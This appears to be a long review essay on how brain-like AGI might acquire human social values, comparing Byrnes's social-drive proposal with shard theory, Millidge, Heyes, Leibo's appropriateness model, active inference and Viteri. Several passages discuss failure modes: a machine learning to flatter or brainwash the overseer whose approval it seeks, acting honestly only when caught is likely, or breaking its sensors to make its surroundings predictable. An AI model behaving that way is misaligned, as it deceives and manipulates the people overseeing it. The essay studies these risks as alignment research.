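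A deeper worry is that the mechanism may depend on a chance of getting caught. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was too implausible to come to mind. But he points out that people can care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, who certainly won't catch them. He also finds that he hates the idea of lying even to people who wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is confident that he is right. Pride in being honest explains that pattern better than fear of exposure does.

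He concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only when they arise in a certain way. Most of the evidence is one man's introspection, and he says he may not be typical. His example of a leader whom power did not corrupt is Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for about 30 years. But Lee never had absolute power, and even a clear case would show only that such a leader is possible.

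### What engineers would have to build

To build these two rewards into a machine, engineers would need to give it concepts of human emotions that its reward code can recognise, ensure that it uses those concepts when it thinks about people, and make the resulting thoughts trigger reward.

The difficulty with the first is one that Byrnes discusses in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. The reward code can't tell where a learned world model keeps the carpenter's pleasure. He considers three ways of finding it:

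- The machine could have human-like emotions of its own, and the code could use them to locate the same emotions in its model of other people, roughly as Byrnes thinks the brain does.
- The machine could watch people for a long time and form concepts of their feelings in order to predict them. Engineers would then look inside the model and label the concepts.
- Engineers could build the concepts by hand.

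He suspects the third is incoherent, because the hard part is connecting "pleased" with the faces, voices and situations that go with it, which has to be learned. He leans towards the second, in which engineers label feelings rather than concepts of norms. But if engineers keep updating the machine's reactions from new labelled examples, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the engineers meant. If they stop, the machine's concepts will keep changing as it learns, and the old reactions will lose their meaning. He tentatively prefers to keep updating, because that is what happens in people.

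The second ingredient, attention to people, is the drive Byrnes thinks would be easy to build. But the programs that detect faces and voices for this drive also help determine who is in the machine's moral circle, the set of beings whose feelings matter to it. If the circle is too small, the machine will be as indifferent to some people as most people are to bacteria, and if it is too large, the machine may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears that could have gone to people.

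Even with good detectors, whom the machine cares about could change. Byrnes notes that some people regard bees as little automatons until they read a blog post, or their friends start caring about bees, and then they care too. So once the drives are in place, reading can change whom they apply to, which is more than his argument about the observer without social drives allowed. Concern can also be withdrawn. He thinks people are always deciding, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly according to which feels better. Sympathy for a suffering person is unpleasant, so a machine with Sympathy Reward would have a standing incentive to decide that the sufferer didn't really count. Human history gives plenty of reason to take this risk seriously, and wiring the machine to respond to people rather than animals, as Byrnes suggests, wouldn't remove it.

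The third ingredient is experience that triggers the rewards. Watching people on video could trigger Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody on the screen is thinking about the viewer. The machine would therefore also have to interact with people who could judge it. Byrnes has in mind only simple conversation, in which someone asks for help with a problem, the machine solves it and the person says "great!"

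### A family, a video library or a conversation

Byrnes thinks a loving human family would probably be a good enough place for a brain-like AGI to grow up, if it had the right drives. He calls this irresponsible speculation, and he isn't convinced that a family is necessary or practical.

Byrnes's practical objection is about speed. A computer chip can switch every half a nanosecond, while most neuron operations are timed to about 5 milliseconds, so the chip is about 10 million times faster. Even if the chip were 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing many things in parallel, a brain-like AGI could still run 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in 7.3 days. Byrnes says the real speed-up could be much lower or higher, because it depends on hardware and algorithms that nobody has.

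People can't speed up to match. If the upbringing required 5,000 hours of live contact, it would take 208 days without a break, nearly 30 times as long as everything else. Developers may also need to train many versions before one comes out right. A team that raised its machines in families could fall far behind teams that thought this unnecessary, rightly or wrongly.

As a partial remedy, Byrnes mentions letting 10 copies of the machine talk to 10 people at once and then merging what they have learned. The 5,000 hours would then take 21 days. With 100 copies they would take about two days, and the conversations would no longer be the bottleneck. This weakens the speed argument against live contact, provided that merging works. A long relationship with one parent seems harder to split a hundred ways, and Approval Reward seems to depend on admiring particular people.

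Byrnes would rather have the AGI learn mainly by watching. Developers can play it videos at high speed and tag the characters who deserve admiration. He thinks educated Westerners overrate explicit teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that cultures rarely pass themselves on through direct teaching. But Lancy also found that adults who do teach directly are mostly trying to control children's behaviour, which looks like evidence that correction matters for learning norms. Byrnes replies, without much confidence, that such correction manages the child at the time and has little to do with how anyone wants the child to behave as an adult.

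A reader objected that babies seem to learn much better from interaction than from watching alone, and suggested a crude simulation of a loving family that could run at the machine's own speed. A language model might play the parents. This would solve the speed problem and let the machine act and get a response. But the machine would learn to want the approval of a simulated parent, and its developers would still have to get it to care about the approval of real people.

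The most natural reading of Byrnes's two accounts is that video would supply most of the knowledge and the sympathy, and a smaller amount of live conversation would supply the approval. No machine yet exists on which to test how small that amount could be.

### Seeming honest and being honest

Parents have little control over whom their teenagers admire, but engineers might have a lot of control over whom a brain-like AGI admires. They could use a program that recognises certain people and make the AGI respond more strongly to them. Byrnes uses the example of a person called Hugh.

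Hugh approves when the machine tells him the truth, when it explains something clearly, and perhaps when it tells him that his design is brilliant. He shows that he is pleased each time, but not all these occasions involve honesty. So the machine is likely to learn to seem the way Hugh wants, which is easier to learn than being that way, because his next reaction depends on how it seems to him. If it wants his approval now, it will flatter him, and if it wants his approval in the long run and is powerful enough, it might brainwash him.

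*Notes on technical alignment* calls this the person-first route to a virtue. You come to value a trait and take pride in it because someone you admire values it. Bob, for example, might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. Engineers could try to make this route work by halting some of the updates after the machine had learned to earn approval honestly but before it learned to flatter. Byrnes doubts that such a moment would exist, because he expects the machine to learn flattery first.

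On the desire-first route, Bob loves the taste of wine. When he sees someone talking about it enthusiastically, the subject excites him, and some of the excitement becomes admiration for the speaker. Approval Reward then makes Bob proud to be the sort of person he has just admired. Byrnes thinks there is also a second mechanism, some kind of cross-talk between Bob's own delight in wine and his thoughts about what others feel. He used to explain it as a false belief that other people share one's tastes. That would have been a problem for his plan, because a clever machine would soon correct the belief. He now thinks no false belief is involved, but he is still unsure of the details.

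He would start a machine with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These aren't moral traits, and any agent with goals has a reason to avoid confusion. But a machine that loved understanding would tend to admire people who explain things truthfully and clearly, and might come to take pride in doing so itself. Flattering Hugh wouldn't satisfy that pride. This is his main reason for preferring the desire-first route, and he thinks he became scrupulous about honesty in the same way.

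He would still give the machine some desire for the approval of real people. It is supposed to share its insights with them, and wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones.

One reader suspected that people who seem to seek the truth are unconsciously choosing which truths to pursue based on status. If so, a machine modeled on them would seek status too. Byrnes replied that status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, and that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. The second point is stronger because it doesn't rely on his disputed theory of the brain.

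The desire-first route is promising for honesty, but it is not clear whether it would work for other norms. A love of understanding doesn't lead to waiting one's turn, for example. Byrnes's one other example is compassion: everybody finds that they benefit from having compassionate people around, and this turns into pride in being compassionate. That may well be true of people, who all need help sometimes, but a machine that needed nothing from anybody would have less occasion to learn the benefits of compassion.

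He admits that the scheme is fragile and roundabout, that nobody designing a truthful machine would invent it without having seen it in people, and that he may like it because it resembles him. His favourite plan is currently to build an AGI of this kind, which would think about the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found. He expects the plan to fail, but says his other ideas seem worse.

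### A childhood that no human has had

If an AGI were within the normal human range in every respect, its makers could argue for its safety by comparing it to people. It would tend to turn out the way people with the same drives and upbringing do. Jilk relies on something like this argument when he appeals to the long human experience of raising children.

Byrnes thinks this argument can't be used, because some part of the machine's nature or upbringing will almost certainly fall outside the human range. The machine probably won't have a human body or grow up in a human community. It might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain can hold, and it might go through childhood in a week, mostly watching videos, while a hundred copies of it talk to a hundred strangers. Engineers will probably copy only some of the human social instincts and deliberately leave others out. Each of these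 changes may be harmless, but no child has grown up under such a combination, so the record of human upbringing doesn't cover it.

The remaining kind of argument is harder. It requires researchers to work out exactly how social drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and then to design both to suit the machine. Byrnes compares the knowledge this would take to a whole textbook that nobody has written. He plans to start by studying why people differ in personality, on the theory that the same innate drives are stronger in some people than in others. The machine would also keep learning after its childhood, so its designers would need to know whether what it learned in childhood would last.

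## The view that most human values are themselves learned from culture

Byrnes's plan depends on social drives that nobody yet knows how to program. It would be much easier to carry out if the human versions of those drives were crude and people got most of their values from the culture around them. Several writers think both are roughly true. They agree with Byrnes that brains learn by prediction and reward, but they give inborn drives a much smaller role.

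The norm "do not steal" is a useful test of theories that people learn most of their values from culture. Nearly every child hears it, and most adults leave other people's things alone even when they could safely take them. Such a theory has to explain how hearing the norm leads people to act on it, and at what point reward plays a role.

### Shards

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, starts from the claim that human values are inaccessible to the genome. Genes cannot specify where a brain will later store its concept of property, just as engineers cannot locate "the carpenter is pleased" in a machine that has not yet learned it. Genes can build only simple circuits that reward things like sugar and perhaps a smiling face, so complex values must form during life.

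On this theory, values form as shards, which are influences on decisions that past reward has built up and certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives friendship as an example. It is a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher. In the example, someone tells a joke and sees her friend smile, which activates her reward centre. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell the joke or to spend time with this friend. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment.) After enough events like this, she has a friendship shard.

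Suppose a boy's father tells him not to take other children's things. At first only his world model changes. Later he picks up a girl's toy car, remembers the rule and gives the car back, and she smiles. The reward comes only after he has obeyed for the first time, and it strengthens thoughts like "that's hers". The father's words made the boy more likely to think of giving the car back.

The boy may come to want something other than the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay in the series, argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it. If the boy was thinking about the girl wanting her car, he may end up caring about that, and he would return the car even if she were asleep. This may answer Byrnes's worry that a penalty for lying teaches only "it's bad to get caught lying". But if the boy was thinking about his father watching from the doorway, the same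 smile would strengthen his caution about being watched. So the theory explains how imperfect rewards could produce someone who is honest when alone, but it doesn't show that they usually would.

Shard theory also predicts that people will follow a norm in some situations but not others. A shard that formed around not taking friends' toys may not activate when someone fills in a tax form, which fits the fact that many scrupulous people take stationery home from the office. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compared the theory with psychological and neuroscientific views of learning. It found that the emphasis on context resembled what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory left out top-down influences that may make value learning less local. This seems to be a real gap, because a parent who says "that counts as stealing too" can extend a norm to a situation in which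 the child has never been rewarded.

A 2022 overview, also titled *Shard Theory*, applies the theory to reinforcement learners in general, both people and programs. If it is right, a brain-like AGI would form shards too, and its engineers would need to supply simple rewards and suitable experience. The inborn social part could then be as small as a program that recognises smiles, which engineers can already write. People might be born without even that, since babies often see a smile just before somebody feeds or holds them and could learn to like smiles that way.

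### Feelings that spread between concepts

Beren Millidge, who draws on both neuroscience and machine learning, proposed a theory that gives language a much larger role in forming human values. He warns in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) that the theory is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects.

Millidge thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts. The cortex learns to predict what it hears and reads, much as a language model does. In doing so, it forms concepts such as honesty and theft, because people constantly talk about them and use them to judge each other. He pictures the concepts as points in a space where related ones lie close together. A separate learned component, the reward model, gives them valence, a good or bad feeling.

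A girl who hears that stealing is wrong first learns to place stealing near "wrong" and "bad" in this space. On Millidge's account, the concept carries no feeling at first, and reward plays a role when a feeling becomes attached to it. This can happen directly, if adults praise her for honesty or scold her for taking things. It can also happen by association, because words like "right" and "good" generally have strong feelings attached already, and the reward model treats nearby concepts alike.

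Millidge describes the space as approximately linear, so a simple formula can illustrate the spread:

R(x) = u · x

Here x is a concept's position, u is the reward model's learned weights, and R(x) is the concept's valence. Suppose the space has two dimensions, u is (1, 0) and "wrong" lies at (−1, 0), so its valence is −1. Picking apples from a neighbour's tree lies at (0, 1), so its valence is 0. The girl then hears a dozen stories in which people call this stealing, and the concept moves 60 per cent of the way towards "wrong", to (−0.6, 0.4). Its valence is now −0.6. If an apple is worth 0.5 to her, the value of picking one has fallen from 0.5 to −0.1, so she doesn't pick one.

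Nobody has rewarded or punished her for anything to do with apples. Reading or listening can therefore create new motives in a learner that already has feelings about a few central concepts. If u were (0, 0), the stories would move the concept just as far, but its valence would stay at 0. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that knowledge alone doesn't motivate, but it makes the practical consequences less bleak. Engineers might need to make only a handful of concepts feel good or bad, and the learner would acquire its other values from culture.

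The same mechanism makes people easy to manipulate. If a propagandist repeats a slogan alongside things an audience already likes, the audience comes to associate the slogan with those things and to feel some of the same liking for it. Millidge uses this to explain why people's views on logically unrelated political issues tend to correlate. He thinks any learner would have this weakness if it kept learning by prediction and seldom got direct rewards to correct its feelings. A brain-like AGI that acquired its norms from reading could therefore lose them through later reading.

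### Asking what one should do

Millidge also describes a way of acting on a norm that bypasses reward. Hunger, cold and danger give strong rewards and punishments, but a comfortable person in a rich country experiences little of this and still has to decide what to do. Millidge thinks such people fall back on asking themselves "what should I do?" Their world model has learned from their culture how people behave when they act as they should, so it can fill in a plan. For example, a well-fed woman alone in an unattended shop asks herself the question, her world model predicts that she should pay, and she pays.

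This is much closer to how a language model completes a text than to how Byrnes thinks brains choose. Millidge expects cultural roles to be powerful while people's basic needs are met but to start to collapse when keeping to them requires great sacrifice, so the same woman might steal if she were starving.

However, the process probably does depend on reward. On Millidge's own account, reward trains the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that does this kind of planning. The woman has presumably learned over many years that asking what she should do, and doing it, tends to turn out well. A con artist with the same world model might ask "what would make this shopkeeper trust me?" and get an equally good answer. Either person could answer both questions by prediction, but that doesn't explain why someone habitually asks one and not the other.

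Byrnes objected that comfortable people still have inborn rewards. Someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress his friends, and Byrnes puts this in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge agreed that gaining status is directly rewarding, but replied that people gain it by living up to whatever their community values, so the same drive can lead to very different conduct in different places. This reply is sensible, but it brings Millidge closer to Byrnes because it accepts that comfortable people still have a social reward.

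Millidge and Byrnes still disagree about what to study. Byrnes studies the inborn circuits. Millidge would study how the cortex attaches reward to concepts, because he thinks the values anyone would want in an AGI come from culture. In his view, engineers wouldn't have to copy the inborn circuits, which conflict with the values people profess about as often as they support them. Engineers could train the machine on human text and then reward it, more consistently than any parent could, for acting on its value concepts. Millidge thinks teaching the machine the concepts is the easiest part. He is least certain about getting it to pursue them, and he doesn't claim to know whether any amount of reinforcement learning would make an agent care about them intrinsically.

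### Norms as a cognitive gadget

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes comes to a similar view from the study of people and other animals. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she argues that there is only weak evidence for inborn mechanisms specialised for norms, which many researchers think humans have. In the best-known model (Sripada and Stich, 2006), one mechanism detects and stores the norms of a child's community, while another motivates the child to comply with them and to punish people who don't. Norms are important and exist everywhere, but this doesn't show that humans have inborn mechanisms for them. Reading and writing are important too, and they are far too recent for humans to have evolved mechanisms specialised for them.

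Heyes thinks genes gave humans a "starter kit" of small adjustments to abilities that other animals also have: better general learning and memory, a bias towards faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards. None of these is specific to norms. Children build the rest through conversation, observation and interaction, and she calls the result a cognitive gadget. She thinks people learn from their culture both particular rules and how to think and feel about norms in general.

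For a two-year-old, "do not steal" means little more than handing things back. When she returns a toy to another child, she gets a hug or a smile, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes her more likely to do it again. Reward therefore shapes her behavior before she understands any rule. She can also learn by watching another child give a toy and get a hug, but only because she has had similar rewards herself.

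After many repetitions, a child comes to enjoy handing something back because a smile has so often followed. She then does it for its own sake. Heyes gives the example of a Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room, at first for the attention and later because standing up felt good in itself, or simply from habit, and who would have found it hard to stop.

Later the girl starts to understand that other people expect her to leave their things alone, and that this is why they smile at her or reprimand her. Adults and friends comment on what people ought to do, and she learns to reason about rules. She also learns to interpret a vague bad feeling as guilt. Heyes thinks people construct guilt and shame this way, from inborn feelings that differ only in whether they are good or bad and how intense they are. Once she can feel guilty, her honesty depends less on whether others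 will punish her.

Heyes also thinks people like the familiar and tend to dislike the unexpected. A small child who is used to people respecting each other's things may therefore be unfriendly to a thief without having any concept of theft. This preference can be defined without social concepts, so engineers could easily give it to a machine. But it would favor whatever behavior was common, so a machine used to living among thieves would be unfriendly to an honest person.

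Some of Heyes's evidence comes from brain imaging. In several studies, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether other people agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. A 2022 study found that people use the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms to learn what a group prefers and to learn which of two boxes earns points. This is good evidence that people learn about norms with general-purpose machinery, but it doesn't explain why agreement is rewarding. The same brain activity could come from an inborn drive for approval or from decades of learning that agreeing with others brings benefits.

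Critics of the gadget theory argue that if thinking about norms helped people survive for long enough, the ability should now be inherited genetically rather than learned from culture. Heyes answers with research on fear. Snakes seem to attract people's attention for genetic reasons, but people learn to fear them by the same computations they use to learn fear of harmless objects such as flowers, and they lose both fears at the same rate. She concludes that genetic evolution has changed perception, attention and motivation but not the central learning processes.

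This answer is easy to reconcile with Byrnes's theory, since his social drives are adjustments to motivation in a brain with a general-purpose learning algorithm. Both he and Heyes argue against specialised learning machinery, and her theory leaves open how elaborate the motivational adjustments are.

There are other serious accounts of norms besides hers. In a broadly sympathetic commentary, Westra and Andrews (2023) suspect that a wider range of psychological and ecological processes is involved. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* describes theories that explain norms through anything from the reduction of prediction errors to inborn adaptations for acquiring norms.

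### Can a culture make kindness the default?

In 2025, a reader of *Foom & Doom 2* compared kindness with object permanence, relying on Heyes's idea of cognitive gadgets. But Heyes's account of norms doesn't support the idea that children absorb kindness without reward, because she says children start learning norms through rewards such as hugs and smiles.

Byrnes's reply that unkindness has occurred to people in every culture shows that the comparison fails. His further claim, that people choose to be kind each time, is less convincing. Someone can know that shoplifting exists and shop for fifty years without considering it. The reader made a similar point when he asked whether cooperating in a fully cooperative game is really a choice. Heyes's Victorian children and Pope and Turner's shards both suggest how a norm could work this way, since habit or context can bring one action to mind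 and leave out the others. Building the habit would still have required reward.

The exchange didn't settle whether culture can create new social drives, as the reader last suggested. Heyes's theory of guilt describes one way this might happen, although culture would build the new drive out of inborn feelings. The exchange also didn't settle how to distinguish learning by reward from absorption by immersion. Heyes proposes one relevant experiment, rewarding children for copying unlikely models, such as outsiders or careless people, to see whether they readily learn to do so.

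### How specific the inborn rewards must be

| Account | Inborn social part | Where reward enters for "do not steal" |
|---|---|---|
| Pope and Turner | Simple reward circuits, perhaps one for smiles | When the child has first given something back and sees a smile |
| Millidge | A direct reward for status, with most value concepts coming from culture | When a bad feeling becomes attached to "stealing", directly or through "wrong" |
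| Heyes | Attention to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards | At the first hugs and smiles, before the child understands the rule |
| Byrnes | Rewards that depend on what one thinks other people feel | When the child thinks of the owner's feelings, or of what people would think of her |

Under any of these accounts, no one is born believing that stealing is wrong. Byrnes told Millidge that he came to value integrity through a combination of social drives and the particular situations he had been in. He now wants to act with integrity for its own sake, and feels at least some pull to do so even when he is certain that nobody will catch him. Pope and Turner could describe a shard in almost the same words. The accounts differ on whether a much cruder drive would have led to the same result.

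The answer matters a great deal to engineers. Byrnes guesses that the inborn drives behind compassion and similar feelings would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Pope has argued that human inborn drives are fairly simple. Byrnes agrees that they are simple compared with a large trained model, but doesn't see how this helps while they remain unknown. Heyes's phrase "greater sensitivity to social rewards" also leaves open how complex the drives are, because it could describe a smile detector or something as elaborate as Approval Reward.

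A smile detector might not be enough to sustain a learned norm. Suppose a machine has learned to assign a value of 1 to returning a borrowed tool because people used to smile when it did. It then works where nobody smiles at it, and returning tools leads to nothing else it values. Under the temporal-difference rule with a learning rate of 0.1, each return reduces the value by a tenth of its current level. The value is below 0.5 after seven returns and below 0.1 after 22, or about three weeks at one return a day.

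People don't usually start stealing after three weeks alone. Habit may stop them for a while, but it works poorly against a strong temptation. Guilt would work better if it stayed unpleasant with nobody there to reinforce it. Byrnes can explain why it would, because he thinks that merely imagining someone's disapproval triggers an inborn reaction. Those who think the inborn part of human values is crude need guilt to be a learned feeling that can sustain itself.

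Millidge thinks the cortex can influence the rewards that train it, because it sends signals to the brain areas that evaluate reward. His example is that people fear a real snake but not a photograph of one, because the cortex overrides a crude alarm from lower regions. If the cortex can also add rewards, someone who has come to approve of honesty could keep rewarding herself for it when she is alone. Engineers could try to build the same feedback loop into a machine, but it would sustain bad values just as well as good ones.

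## The view that predicting people can be enough to behave like them

Every account so far requires reward at some point before a person acts on a norm. Millidge came closest to leaving it out, in his example of the woman who pays in an unattended shop. Some researchers think people act this way nearly all the time. If they are right, a machine that predicted people well enough might need no special drive to be decent. It would wait in a queue, for example, because people in its position do.

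### What would someone like me do?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, model people as if each had a large language model in the brain (*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, 2024). They borrow March and Olsen's idea that people decide as though answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

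In the model, a person has a memory, a prediction network, and a workspace for whatever bears on the present decision. When she observes something, related memories enter the workspace. The network answers the first two questions and adds its answers. It then predicts what she will do next, and she does it. In simplified form:

a ~ p( · | z)

Here z is the content of the workspace, p is the network's probability for each possible continuation, and ~ means that the action a is sampled from those probabilities, as a language model samples its next word.

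For example, if Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, it is that she eats the banana. The model predicts both without ever calculating how much she enjoys apples or minds letting Bob down.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people and that a reward theory could account for the same facts, but they think their own theory is simpler. A good enough network could predict what somebody trying to maximise a quantity would do, so it can reproduce the behaviour that reward theories explain, and nobody has to posit a reward function. Their theory also easily explains tastes that follow from behaviour. For example, a man who remembers enjoying Mongolian folk music on many evenings concludes that he is the kind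 of person who likes it, and plays it again.

The theory's claim to be simple is doubtful, because the network has to learn from a vast record of human conduct that has already been shaped by whatever motivates people. The theory may explain how a newcomer picks up a way of life without explaining why anyone lived that way in the first place. It is also less reassuring for engineers than it sounds, because if a network can behave like any reward-maximiser, it can behave like a ruthless one when the workspace describes one.

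The theory has a large gap as an account of the brain. Leibo and colleagues concede that it doesn't immediately suggest a role for dopamine, which reinforcement learning helps explain. Their model also assumes that a predicted action gets performed, but Byrnes says brains don't turn predictions into actions like this. These objections wouldn't trouble Leibo and colleagues much, because they judge a theory by its usefulness and don't claim to describe how people really are. Even if brains don't work this way, engineers could build a machine that does.

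### Disapproval without punishment

A sanction, in this theory, is any word or act that conveys social approval or disapproval. Suppose an agent remembers seeing a man push into a queue. Now edit the memory so that a stranger mutters at him. The agent is sensitive to sanctions if the edit makes it less likely to push in:

p(push in | memory with the muttering) < p(push in | memory without it)

Nobody has punished the agent, and it didn't need to be there, since hearing the story as gossip would have the same effect. Heyes's two-year-old, by contrast, starts by getting hugs herself.

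The theory also offers an explanation of why people may obey a rule when nobody is watching. Leibo and colleagues describe people who think a new law is misguided and at first obey it only where somebody might enforce it. At this stage, they retrieve the rule from memory each time they need it. After enough repetition, the rule becomes part of the prediction network itself, which the paper calls consolidation, and people may then obey it even when they are alone. If the network predicts that the agent will obey, the agent obeys without weighing what it would gain by breaking the rule against the risk of being caught.

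Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms. They assume that the newcomer can tell which actions are sanctions, and that its prediction network is similar enough to everyone else's. A brain-like AGI could meet the first condition by reading. The second is harder, because the newcomer's network would have to respond to disapproval as other people's networks do, as well as predict their responses. The queue example expressed that response as w, the weight an agent gives to disapproval, but here it is implicit in the network.

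Human text describes many people who stop when others mutter at them, and also con artists who stop only when it suits them. A machine that predicts this text could behave like either, depending on its answer to "what kind of person am I?" A new machine lacks the decades of memories that an adult can use to answer, so its developers would have to give it a character or accept whichever one its training data made likely.

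Even a machine that adopted its community's norms perfectly might behave badly. Leibo and colleagues point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that what a community finds appropriate does not neatly match what is morally good.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, makes prediction the basis of action. It holds that people act to make some of their expectations come true. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can either revise the expectation or put on a jumper. On this theory, wanting something means expecting to observe it.

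An agent of this kind prefers plans with low expected free energy. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, write this quantity as a sum. It rises with the distance between the outcomes that the agent predicts and those it prefers, and with the ambiguity of what it would see, and it falls with how much the agent would learn. The part that contains the preferences is commonly written

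−E[ln P(o | C)]

where o is an observation, C stands for the agent's preferences, and P(o | C) is how strongly those preferences lead it to expect o. E means the average over the observations it predicts if it follows the plan.

Suppose an agent in a queue can observe either calm people or annoyed ones. It predicts that waiting leaves everyone calm and that pushing in annoys them with probability 0.8. The table gives the preference term for three versions of C, with the agent's predictions the same in every row.

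| Preferences C | Cost of waiting | Cost of pushing in | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm 0.9, annoyed 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.86 | waiting |
| calm 0.5, annoyed 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | neither |
| calm 0.1, annoyed 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.54 | pushing in |

The agents know equally well what annoys people. They differ only in C, as the earlier agents differed only in w, and C and w can be converted into each other. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) note in *Active inference* that one could read a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference, or the other way round. In the first row, ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 is about 2.2, so this C has the same effect as a reward function that gives disapproval a weight of 2.2.

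The theories differ in other ways. An active inference agent explores even if it has no preferences, because it counts learning as a benefit. It also tries to see outcomes in proportion to its expectations instead of spending all its time in the best state. But neither difference makes it care about the people in the queue, which requires somebody or something to supply a suitable C.

Engineers often supply the agent's preferences. Torresan and colleagues say that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify them. They compared four hand-written sets of preferences in a simple grid world and found that agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how the world worked. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes an even more direct method, in which some researchers reuse the reward functions of existing reinforcement learning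 environments. Byrnes could raise his usual objection to such an agent unchanged.

An agent can also acquire preferences by watching others. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021) proposes a method by which an agent learns its prior preferences from expert behaviour. This matters for upbringing because what the agent observes changes what it wants. It has this effect because the designers connected observation to the agent's prior preferences (C). The same connection would give the machine a burglar's preferences if the expert were a burglar, so developers would have to choose carefully whom it learns from.

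Sajid and colleagues instead let agents learn preferences from their own experience. They used a modified FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses ice and tries not to fall into a hole. When they removed the reward, an agent could come to prefer the outcomes it tended to reach, and could end up seeking the holes. A machine that learned preferences this way would benefit from a kind household, but in an unkind one it might come to prefer being shouted at.

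*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) equates having no prior preference about something with "liking whatever we predict will happen". Leaving out C, the agent's prior preferences, therefore doesn't make it a neutral observer that behaves politely. It would like an angry queue as much as a calm one, as long as it predicted the anger.

### Raising a predictor in a household

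Scott Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware, network design and learning algorithm. He thinks competition favours minds that can cooperate on a large scale. He expects that octopuses who had invented modern neural networks would have roughly human values, because they would first have needed factories, supply chains and trust between strangers. But he worries that an AI could become powerful long before it became wise. The step from cooperation to human values is also weak, since members of a civilisation devoted to paperclips could cooperate very well with each other. Viteri acknowledges this difficulty but leaves it for a later essay.

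Byrnes replied that an environment isn't training data until someone specifies how situations turn into losses or rewards. A rock raised in a loving family, for example, just sits there. He also described a program that wanders around the house until it finds a chess set and then plays against itself for ten years. It learns only chess, even though it shares a home with the family's children.

Viteri suggested using the loss that language models use, which trains the machine to predict what comes next. Byrnes worked out what this would mean for a machine that watched the household through a camera. When the mother said "How are", the machine would say "you doing, my sweet child?", finishing her question instead of answering it as a child would. It would say "I'm hungry" when other people were likely to say so, never because it was hungry itself. If engineers gave it an internal hunger signal,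 it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video.

This is a good objection to prediction on its own, because a household contains several people and the loss doesn't specify which of them the machine is. Leibo and colleagues avoid the problem by having the network predict what Alice in particular will do and then using that prediction as her action. Somebody building a machine would have to do the same and also connect its internal states to its picture of itself.

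Viteri's remedy was to separate what the model observes from what it does. At each step the model would receive an observation, train to predict it from its earlier summary, and then write a new summary and an action. He expected the model to choose actions that made its surroundings more predictable. A critic in the discussion pointed out that the easiest way to make them predictable might be for the model to break its sensors.

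Byrnes doubted that the training would favour such actions at all. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the training texts have the letter A, then B, then ten random characters, and the rest have A followed by a row of Cs. After an A, writing C would make everything that followed easy to predict. But a trained predictor will still give B a probability of 99.9 per cent, because the loss measures only how well it predicts the text it is given. Viteri accepted this for an ordinary predictor but thought his loop was different. It could be, if the training gave an action credit for the lower prediction error that came after it. Then the machine would in effect have a reward function:

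r = ln p(next observation)

Reward would be back, and it would favour a predictable household over a kind one.

Viteri also proposed a "kindergarten" in which language models exchange messages while each trains on text from the internet. A model that lied would lose partners whose information could help it predict. This gives the models some reason not to lie, but only to those whose information they need, and only when the lie might be discovered. Byrnes objected that human children don't begin by reading the internet, so the proposal was no longer much like a childhood.

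Near the end of the exchange, Byrnes asked about an AI built exactly like a sociopath's brain and raised in a loving family. Viteri agreed that it would grow up to be a sociopath, and restricted his claim to agents above some level of competence, which he couldn't yet specify. This concedes most of the claim in the title. He was more persuasive when he said that programmers have to build something in but can do it lightly, by shaping the loop through which the machine interacts with its environment. If he is right, the practical question is how little they need to build in.

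### Adding imitation to a brain-like machine

Developers can combine prediction with planning. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that nearly every approach to AI allows some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Even if human brains don't imitate the way language models do, he argued, engineers could modify a brain-like algorithm so that it did. They could use 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it to imitate the best human data, or combine an early version with a language model. He expects them to try, because they would get useful results sooner. He was discussing how suddenly powerful AI might arrive, but that much imitation would probably give the AI human habits as well as human skills.

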